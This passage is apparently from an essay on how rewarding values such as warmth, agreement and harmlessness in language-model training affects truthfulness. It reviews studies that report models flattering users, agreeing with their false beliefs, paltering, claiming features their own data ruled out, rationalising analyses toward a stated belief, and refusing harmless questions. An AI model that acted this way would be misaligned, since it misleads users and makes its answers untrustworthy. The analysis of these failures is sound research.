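The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that a patient has an infection at 0.25, and a test comes back positive 2.72 times as often in infected people as in healthy ones. After a positive result, the odds are 0.68 and the probability is 0.40. Korbak and colleagues accordingly treat the reference model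 as the starting belief, the reward factor exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the revised belief. In the coughing example, the annotators' wish to comfort people changes the answer as much as a positive test changes the doctor's opinion. With β = 0.5, it has the same effect as two independent positive tests, since 2.72 × 2.72 is about 7.39.

The comparison has limits because the formula describes what the model writes, not what it believes. The figure of 0.8 is how often the reference model writes the accurate answer, not how confident it is that coughing is useless. The trained model might still represent the medical facts correctly while writing the false answer more often. Real training may also fall short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once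 the model has moved a certain distance. The figures 0.40 and 0.65 therefore illustrate how the reward works and don't predict what a particular chatbot would do.

### Rewarding tone without changing the claim

A rewarded value takes the place of evidence when the reward changes the odds between incompatible claims for a reason unrelated to which of them is true. The resemblance to Bayes' rule doesn't show that this has happened, because every reward has it, including harmless ones. For example, an extra point for gentle wording, given to both the accurate and the false answer, would leave the odds between them at 0.25.

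In practice the model can word each claim bluntly or gently. Suppose it gives the accurate answer bluntly 60 per cent of the time and gently 20 per cent, and the false answer bluntly 15 per cent and gently 5 per cent. The developer adds one point for gentle wording, with β = 1. Gentle answers rise from 25 to 48 per cent of all answers, but 80 per cent of all answers are still accurate.

This works because gentle wording is equally common in true and false answers. Suppose instead that accurate answers are mostly blunt (70 per cent of all answers are accurate and blunt, 10 per cent accurate and gentle) and false answers are mostly gentle (5 per cent false and blunt, 15 per cent false and gentle). The same extra point for gentle wording now raises the share of false answers from 20 to 32 per cent, even though no answer is rewarded for being false.

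This makes Douglas's distinction difficult to apply to training. An annotator may be thinking only of tone, which is an acceptable reason, and the result may still be the same as if values had played a direct role. A developer therefore has to ask what the annotators had in mind and also measure how often the answers are right before and after training.

### Applying the distinction

Refusing a dangerous request is one of the easier cases. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, an annotator who prefers a refusal is deciding whether the model should answer, much as a scientist decides whether to publish results that someone could misuse. That decision may rest directly on a value. Rewarding the model for saying that no such method exists would be different, because the value would then determine what the model presents as true.

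Gentler wording is also acceptable if it doesn't change the claim. "Coughing may not be the most reliable way to stop a heart attack" changes the claim, because it implies that coughing sometimes works.

Warnings about medicines illustrate the indirect role. Missing a dangerous combination of drugs can be much worse than giving a needless warning, so a developer may want the model to warn people even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a wrong warning and 8 for staying silent about a real danger. By the formula for inductive risk given earlier, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1 + 8), or 10 per cent. But if the model is only 10 per cent sure and says flatly that two medicines are dangerous together, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. Concern for the user can justify an early warning, but the wording still has to match the evidence, so the model should say that the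 medicines *might* be dangerous together and that the user should ask a pharmacist.

Denying a hurtful statistic is harder to excuse. Suppose someone newly diagnosed with cancer asks how many patients survive for five years, and good studies put the figure at 10 per cent. An annotator who rewards the answer "most people recover" has given kindness a direct role. Douglas allows the consequences of a mistake to raise the standard of evidence, so the annotator might argue that the model should have very strong evidence before saying anything so painful. But a higher standard could justify only silence or an admission of uncertainty. The denial is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and if the statistic is 95 per cent likely to be right, the denial is at most 5 per cent likely to be. The same applies to a well-supported statistic that reflects badly on a social group. A developer may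 reward a model for explaining the causes of a difference or the limits of the data, but not for saying that the difference doesn't exist.

Douglas regards the suppression of unwelcome research as clear bias, but accepts that scientists may hold back results that others could misuse. The purpose of the silence probably explains the difference. Suppose a government forbids chatbots to mention that soldiers once shot protesters in a certain city. A model that declines to discuss the shootings seems to be doing what it does when it refuses to explain nerve agents, but the government wants people not to believe that the shootings happened, while the refusal about nerve agents is meant to prevent misuse. It also matters whether users can tell that something has been left out. They can if the model says "I can't discuss that", but a history of the city that skips the year of the shootings doesn't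 alert them to the omission.

A ban can even make a falsehood more common when nobody has rewarded it. Korbak and colleagues describe how to model an absolute ban, such as one on swearing, by giving the forbidden texts a probability of zero and keeping all other texts in their original proportions. Suppose that when users ask about the protest, the reference model describes the shootings 90 per cent of the time, declines to answer 6 per cent of the time and says that the protest ended peacefully 4 per cent of the time. If the developer forbids only the description of the shootings, the model will decline 60 per cent of the time and give the false answer 40 per cent of the time, ten times as often as before.

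Contested terms need different treatment because values can help decide what a word means. Lewens discusses how Public Health England counted deaths from COVID-19. At first it counted any death after a positive test, and later its daily reports counted only deaths within 28 days of one. Officials chose the first definition to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. Their concern for public health shaped the definition, but the number of deaths that met it was a matter of fact. A developer may therefore reward outputs that use an official definition, as long as they specify which one. It would be wrong to reward outputs for using whichever definition gives the more reassuring total and presenting that total simply as "the number of people who died of COVID". A word such as "terrorist" is more difficult because it expresses condemnation that a precise definition may not remove.

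### Are values ever evidence?

Lewens thinks Douglas's ban is too broad. Douglas defends it by saying that "wishing does not make it so", but moral argument is not the same as wishing. A good case for using rats in a vaccine study depends on the lives the vaccine could save and how much the rats would suffer, not on how cute rats are or how bored the researchers would be without them. Moral reasons can support some conclusions better than others, so they may count as evidence for any moral content in a scientific claim.

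Lewens gives an example from conservation biology. In 2012 Frankham and colleagues compared definitions of "species" and recommended those that do most to conserve biodiversity. They opposed a definition that tends to split small, isolated populations into separate species, because conservationists might then hesitate to let the populations interbreed, and the animals would suffer from inbreeding. The benefit to wildlife was therefore among their reasons for a scientific conclusion about which definitions to use.

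Douglas has since narrowed the point to say that normative claims cannot support *descriptive* ones. That version suits chatbots well. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong, moral reasons are the right grounds for an answer, and annotators may reward an answer because of them. Moral reasons are not the right grounds for an answer about how many people were enslaved.

### Judging choices by their aims

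Other critics would replace the distinction rather than narrow it. Kevin Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds that it can be interpreted in two ways and focuses instead on the several goals science can have. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan, and separately Kristen Intemann, argue that research often has practical aims as well as epistemic ones, and that scientists may choose a method because it serves the practical aims, for instance by giving a usable result quickly.

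This fits some features of a good chatbot better than Douglas's distinction does. In an emergency, "Call an ambulance now" should come before any discussion of what researchers have studied. That order is easy to defend if the aim is to get help to someone in time, but it has little to do with how much evidence is enough.

Aims can also justify rewarding false answers. If a company aims to keep users calm, the comforting false answer may serve that aim very well. Intemann would require the aims to have democratic support, which excludes many commercial ones, but a majority might also prefer comforting falsehoods on some subjects. Lewens quotes Elliott as accepting that ethical values are irrelevant when scientists decide whether to *believe* that a hypothesis is true. A user who asks whether coughing works wants to know what to believe, so even on this view the developer should not reward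 the false answer.

### Turning values into instructions

Parker (2023), in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science*, suggests a way to serve practical aims while keeping to the value-free ideal. Before the research begins, people work out what their values imply for it and write this down without mentioning the values. Parker imagines regional planners who worry about deaths from heat and ask climate scientists about future summers. They agree that the scientists should estimate how often hot days, heatwaves and runs of hot nights will occur. Hot nights have priority, because most heat-related deaths happen when people can't cool down at night. Where some error is unavoidable, they prefer overestimates to underestimates. A different team could follow these instructions without knowing about the planners' worries.

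A developer could do the same for the coughing question. To prevent deaths, it could tell annotators to check medical claims against current guidelines, prefer answers that put the urgent action first, and favour advice to call an ambulance when the symptoms are unclear. The annotators would not have to decide what kindness requires.

People can also write instructions to produce a result they have chosen. Parker imagines planners who oppose all development and insist on climate models that are known to exaggerate warming. To rule this out, Parker requires research to be "genuinely probative", meaning that its design must not make one conclusion almost certain regardless of the truth. Developers could test a reward in a similar way by pairing the question about coughing, where the reassuring answer is false, with a question from someone who fears that a single sneeze means a heart attack,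 where the reassuring answer is true. If the reward favours reassurance both times, it does not depend on the evidence.

One objection is that Parker's approach merely relabels value judgements as epistemic preferences. Parker replies that it moves them to an earlier stage, where the value-free ideal allows them. But Parker admits that values can still influence the research just as much, so the approach won't satisfy anyone who wanted them to make no difference. Researchers would have to publish the instructions but not the values behind them, partly because some evidence suggests that stating one's values can unfairly reduce public confidence in the findings. That is a weak excuse for a company to withhold its values when it has a commercial interest in what its chatbot says. Its users have good reason to want to know why the instructions favour one kind of answer.

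### Can people hand their values over?

In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) doubts that people can write down their values for someone else to apply. Suppose you want to cross a road as a truck approaches, and you ask an expert whether you have time. The expert has to estimate the truck's speed and weigh your life against your wish to reach the other side. Telling the expert to err on the side of safety is little help unless you say by how much. Parker partly anticipates this problem, noting that instructions should normally state how much more one goal matters than another.

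Winsberg replies that there are far too many such weights to state. In a model of how a minimum price for alcohol would affect South Africa, researchers divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Ten groups would have shown whether the policy hurt the very poorest. Someone who cares most about saving lives might think this detail a distraction, while someone who cares most about poverty would insist on it. A large model involves many choices like this, and the modellers may not know which of their values influenced those choices.

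The problem remains in training even though a reward is a set of exact numbers, because those numbers come from annotators' choices. Winsberg argues that choices reveal only a mixture of what people believe and what they want. A shopper who leaves the corn flakes on the shelf may dislike them, or may think there is a spider in the box. Likewise, the comforting answer's one-point lead may come from annotators' kindness, their ignorance of medicine, or both, and the Bradley–Terry rule cannot separate these causes.

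Checking the facts before annotators judge kindness would partly separate judgments of accuracy from judgments of kindness. This should work well for coughing, where doctors can check the one main claim. It would work much less well for a summary of the arguments over alcohol pricing, because every sentence involves a decision about what to include, and experts' values may affect which facts they think matter.

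Winsberg tentatively suggests that the people who will live with the consequences should join the experts in making such decisions, instead of sending them a list of values. He admits that this also has serious problems. The experts would still have to explain the options, which they could hardly do without presupposing some values of their own, and someone would have to decide when the experts and the public disagreed.

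## What happens to accuracy when warmth, agreement or harmlessness is rewarded?

Whether a reward for gentle wording lowers accuracy depends on how often the gentle answers are the false ones, and only experiments on real models can show how often that happens. The most careful experiment on warmth is the Oxford Internet Institute study that produced the "fascinating" reply about coughing.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

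The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models on the warmer answers: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning.

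The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions: 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 500 from TruthfulQA about common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative, and 125 about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its marking.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.4 points.

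They also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user said something sad, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.2. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. The warm models made about 7.6 points more errors even when users gave no opinion, so sycophancy, the extra agreement with mistaken users, accounts for only roughly 3.4 of the 11 points.

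These averages are hard to reconcile with the increase of 10 to 30 points reported in the study's abstract and presented as the main finding in the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. The detailed tables in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), help to explain the difference. The table below shows the extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests.

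| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User with a false belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The average accuracy loss on plain questions is 6.8 points, and only Mistral-Small lost more than 10. Qwen lost close to 30 when a sad user stated a false belief, so the headline range describes the worse conditions. Sadness didn't increase the loss for every model. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

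Several controls suggest that warmth is the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth.

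In a final control, they instructed the unmodified models to be warm. The losses were smaller and less consistent. In the preprint's tables, Qwen lost 4.1 points on plain questions under this instruction, while Llama-70B gained 4.4.

Training on warm examples could teach a model to make mistakes even if the facts in them are unchanged. The researchers suggest that in human writing warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction. Training on warm text may strengthen that whole pattern, including the parts that the examples left out. GPT-4o may also have blurred some facts while rewriting, and a check of 50 of the 3,667 answers could easily miss this.

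Because the models were only trained to imitate examples, the study can't show how much a reward for warmth would reduce accuracy. A reward that also counts accuracy can penalise a warm falsehood, which imitation can't do. But a reward for warmth alone might push a model much further than a few thousand examples did. The results apply most directly to companies that customise existing models for companionship or counselling, many of which probably use this kind of fine-tuning. All five models date from 2024.

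### How agreement gets into a reward

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter a user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when annotators' preferences will produce it.

If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model can agree or correct the mistake. A reward model learns which to favour from annotators' comparisons of agreeing and correcting answers. If the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer are positive on average across these pairs, an ideal reward model will on average score agreement higher. Training on its scores will then make agreement more common, at least while the reward has only a mild influence.

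The strength of annotators' preferences matters as well as their direction. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in four pairs out of five, the log-odds for each of those pairs are about 0.4. If the agreeing answer in the fifth pair is plainly wrong and only 1 per cent prefer it, the log-odds are about −4.6. The average is −0.6, so the reward favours correction even though annotators leaned towards agreement in most pairs. Annotators can therefore mildly prefer flattery without making the reward favour agreement overall, provided they reject obvious falsehoods firmly enough. The model's starting point also matters, because a reward that favours agreement has little to reinforce if the model almost never agrees with a particular mistake.

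Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Annotators may prefer agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, the problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answers.

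Researchers have tested how often rewards favour agreement. To each of a set of factual questions, they added a user's wrong suggestion. They then generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Next, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward therefore made the model more truthful on most of the prompts, and a developer could find out in advance which prompts needed attention.

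*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the sycophancy many papers blame on preference training is present before that training starts. The study used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it flatters the user when giving personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

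Preference training clearly helped in some of their tests on factual questions. It reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave up correct answers from 50.9 to 45.1 per cent, and SmolLM3's rate from 53.4 to 48.0 per cent. But the same stage made Tülu 3 echo users' opinions more often, raising the rate from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent. Perhaps annotators and data designers penalise a wrong sum more reliably than an answer that echoes the user's political views.

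Rewarding checkable answers did not reliably curb agreement with users either. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent over a further training stage of this kind. Tülu 3 barely changed at the same stage, so the rise may be peculiar to OLMo 3. The models Yang and colleagues studied are also far smaller than commercial ones, whose developers rarely publish the intermediate stages. Still, Shapira and colleagues' analysis would predict mixed results, since a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others can raise or lower agreement overall.

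### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product did involve a reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

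OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Thumbs-up ratings also fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because the person who asked the question also judges the answer.

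OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It has since called that decision wrong and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback.

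All this comes from OpenAI, which described its account as an early assessment. The company published no comparison between versions with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also didn't say how many factual errors the update caused. If the account is right, it contains evidence for both sides, because one reward made the model more sycophantic and another had been restraining its sycophancy.

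Sycophancy continued after the withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

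These two studies measure support for the user, which may sometimes be deserved. Studies of questions with right answers find that sycophancy varies widely between models and between sets of questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes a test in which the user objects without giving a reason. Among the questions that passed its screening, the objection changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer 38.6 per cent of the time and Gemma-2-9B's 0.8 per cent of the time. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models on tasks that go beyond text, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sycophancy rate of about 1 per cent on one set of questions and over 70 per cent on another. An average over all questions can therefore hide the ones on which a model gives in to the user.

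### What harmlessness training costs

Training for harmlessness teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it may also weaken the model's other abilities. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and cites earlier work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

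The amount of accuracy lost to safety training varies greatly. *Safety Tax* (2025) compared two sets of safety examples for training a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training on SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning about safety, reduced the model's average accuracy on reasoning problems by 7.09 per cent. Training on DirectRefusal reduced it by 30.91 per cent, but also made the model safer than SafeChain did. As in the warmth study, the models learned from examples and not from a reward.

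Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to use rewards to prevent the loss of accuracy. They scored the model separately on whether it recognised a harmful request in its reasoning, kept both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, made the two consistent, and offered useful advice when it refused. They trained it on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time.

At each step, the method calculates one adjustment that would make the model safer and another that would make it reason better. If the two pull in opposite directions, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that opposes the reasoning one. With g_s for the safety adjustment and g_r for the reasoning adjustment, the corrected safety adjustment is

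g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

For example, let g_s be (3, −4) and g_r be (0, 2), where each number is a change to one of the model's parameters. Then g_s · g_r is −8, and the correction turns g_s into (3, 0). This keeps the change to the first parameter, which makes the model safer, and removes the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning. If g_s · g_r is zero or positive, the correction leaves g_s as it is.

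Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals without a loss of general reasoning, on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is narrower, because it holds only approximately, for small steps, and covers only the kinds of reasoning problem included in training. A model could therefore stay as good at mathematics but become worse at history. The correction also discards some of the safety signal, so the method chooses reasoning problems that conflict with safety as little as possible.

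Needless refusals are a separate problem from wrong answers, since they affect whether the model answers at all. In the warmth study, the original Llama-70B produced phrases that signal a refusal in 633 of 14,000 responses across all versions of the medical exam questions, compared with 50 for the warm version and 710 for the cold version. Most of those refusals were presumably needless, because the questions came from an ordinary exam. Warmth thus made this model refuse less often but also made its answers less accurate. The researchers left refusals out of their error rates, so some of the warm model's extra mistakes may come from questions that the original had refused to answer.

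In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that later training made this calibration clearly worse. The result covers only one model, and the later training aimed at helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Wu and colleagues still found severe overconfidence in more recent models, but their tests don't show whether safety training caused it.

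The reward formula suggests one way training can do this. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and these figures match how often each is right. If the first answer earns one more point of reward than the second, then with β = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.92. Training has added no information about the question, but the model's probabilities now make it look much more certain. This can happen with any reward, including one for accuracy that ignores confidence. Scoring rules that reward well-calibrated confidence are designed to prevent it.

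### Does the loss come from the value or the training?

Rewarding agreement makes a model less accurate to some extent, even if the developer trains it carefully, because the reward favours a false answer when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. They haven't tested this version, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

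Warmth has no such built-in conflict with truth, as the gentle, accurate answer about coughing shows. The Llama-70B results support this. Fine-tuning for warmth lowered the model's score on plain questions by 4.8 points, while an instruction to be warm raised it. But the two methods may not have made the model equally warm, and Qwen lost accuracy under both, so this evidence is only suggestive. The Oxford researchers recommend rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. They tested neither approach, and say it remains unclear whether such methods can preserve both qualities.

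Harmlessness requires a model to withhold some true information, such as how to make a nerve agent, but refusing that request doesn't require it to become worse at algebra. Results from SafeChain and SAVeR² suggest that much of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. It is harder to say how much, because *Safety Tax* found that the method with the smaller loss also gave less protection, and the claim that a model can have both a small loss and strong protection rests mainly on Sun and colleagues' own tests.

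So most of the measured loss of accuracy from warmth and harmlessness probably comes from how developers trained models to have these traits. That is encouraging only if developers test for the loss. Standard tests showed little of the damage to the Oxford models, and OpenAI's tests did not detect the change in GPT-4o. A developer who rewards warmth should at least compare the model's error rates on questions from users who are sad, mistaken or both, before and after training.

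## Do rewarded values change a model's reasoning, or only what it says?

A higher error rate doesn't show what training has changed inside a model. Suppose a model trained for warmth tells frightened users that coughing can stop a heart attack. Training may have raised the model's own estimate of whether coughing works. Or the estimate may be as low as before, but what the model says no longer matches it. The model may also rationalise, writing out reasoning to fit a conclusion it already favours.

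A model whose estimate has changed will probably repeat the mistake wherever the fact matters, such as when drafting a first-aid leaflet. If only the assertion has changed, the model may still get the leaflet right. Rationalisation can accompany either problem, and it makes the mistake harder to spot because the model gives reasons for its answer.

### Telling the effects apart

Researchers can't observe a model's estimate directly, so they infer it. They can ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model gives each option, or show the model a claim as somebody else's and ask whether it is true. They can also train a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If these measures still indicate that coughing is useless while the model recommends it to users, what the model says no longer matches its estimate. If all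 the measures change along with the recommendation, the estimate itself has probably changed.

Researchers can detect rationalisation by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the conclusion the model has a reason to favour. A model is rationalising if it dismisses a small trial that finds coughing useless but accepts an equally small one that finds it helpful. Random data provide a stricter check because they contain no real pattern.

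### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared what models claimed with what they seemed to estimate, before and after RLHF. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

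The researchers used two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and a copy of each trained with RLHF to satisfy users immediately. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, a user wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The model also had a list of the products' features. The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, in which the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or omitted this information. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

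| What the list said | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after RLHF | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Nothing | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Liang and colleagues also asked about the feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability of the first word of the model's reply as a measure of its internal belief. After RLHF, the models made many more positive claims, especially where this probability was low. The researchers conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

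They measure this with a Bullshit Index, defined as

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's estimate that a statement is true and its claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is 0 if claims follow estimates perfectly. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it estimates, since a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. An index of 1 means that claims and estimates are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

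A rise of that size doesn't prove indifference, because the index can rise similarly when a model requires less evidence before asserting a statement. For example, a model might estimate that four statements have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 of being true. If it asserts those above 0.5 and denies the rest, the index is 0.05. If it instead asserts all those above 0.2, the index is 0.27, even though its claims still depend entirely on its estimates.

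A lower threshold might explain some of the claims about products whose lists didn't mention the feature. But no reasonable threshold would allow the trained models to claim a feature that their own list ruled out, which they did about 70 per cent of the time in such cases. They made the claim less often in these cases than when the list didn't mention the feature, so the facts still affected their claims somewhat.

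After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top user satisfaction rating. The models also did more paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how well a purchase served the buyer. A reward that penalised only false statements would not penalise paltering. But the paltering figures rely on another model's judgement of the answers, and in the researchers' checks people often disagreed about which answers were paltering.

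The setting also made the problem more likely. Users couldn't check the features, and the researchers chose the cheapest product because a false "yes" about it would be especially welcome. The experiment shows that a reward for immediate satisfaction can make a small model's claims differ from its estimates. It doesn't show how much this happens in a large commercial model whose developer also rewards accuracy.

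### The polite liar

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) claims more generally that RLHF by its nature produces indifference to truth. In one example, a model with no access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. According to DeVilling, annotators prefer full, fluent and confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound as if it knows. DeVilling doesn't claim that the model intends to deceive. The indifference is in the reward, so "liar" in the title is slightly misleading.

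The argument assumes that annotators usually prefer confidence to accuracy, and that accuracy earns no reward of its own. Neither is true of RLHF in general. OpenAI's final instructions for judging InstructGPT put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, and the rewards that Shapira and colleagues tested usually favoured correcting the user. DeVilling acknowledges that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its principles, but argues that human preferences still favour helpfulness. The paper reports no new data to support this empirical claim.

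Both assumptions were close to true in the shopping experiment, since the model was trained to satisfy users who couldn't check what it told them. The experiment therefore supports a conditional version of DeVilling's argument, that models become less truthful if the people rating them reward confidence and can't detect mistakes.

DeVilling's point about wording holds even without these assumptions. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its estimates are calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users will trust all 50 equally and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The answers sound more confident than the model is, even though nobody has rewarded flattery or falsehood. DeVilling proposes comparing how confident an answer sounds with how strong the evidence for it is, but admits that measuring the evidence is an unsolved problem.

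### Data analysts with opposite beliefs

The clearest recent evidence of rationalisation comes from AI models that analyse data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 an international survey and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, and 20 agents received each version. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent wrote and ran its own code, tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, and chose one to report.

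Agents with the pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and those with the opposite belief that it reduces support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same survey, and the gap between teams with opposing views was 0.028. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the expected direction, with a gap of 0.008, which can't have come from the data.

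The agents' logs show that the gap arose after the first round, in which the two groups found almost the same thing. In one comparison, two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical negative results from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Adjusting is good practice, but only the agent whose belief the result contradicted planned to do it.

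The results also depended on whether an analysis counted the immigrants living in a country or those who had recently arrived. Analyses of recent arrivals were more likely to give positive results, and the pro-immigration agents used that measure more often. The analysis that agents finally reported tended to suit their belief better than the average analysis from their last round.

A strong prior belief can justify examining a surprising result more closely, so some of the difference might reflect a changed estimate rather than rationalisation. But a report of what a survey shows should not include what the analyst believed beforehand. And if an agent runs 100 analyses and reports one that fits its belief without mentioning the others, readers cannot correct for that belief.

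The researchers tested three other questions, including whether coffee affects health, and found similar gaps. Of 160 reports across the four questions, 137 passed another AI system's review for major errors of method. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports, and most reviewers passed each of 31. A developer who rewarded only reports that pass such a review would still be rewarding rationalisation. Miao and colleagues suggest running many agents with different beliefs and checking how extreme the reported result is compared with the results of all the acceptable analyses.

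*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly found that AI analysts testing the same hypothesis on the same data reached different conclusions depending on the persona in their instructions. Excluding analyses that failed a compliance check narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

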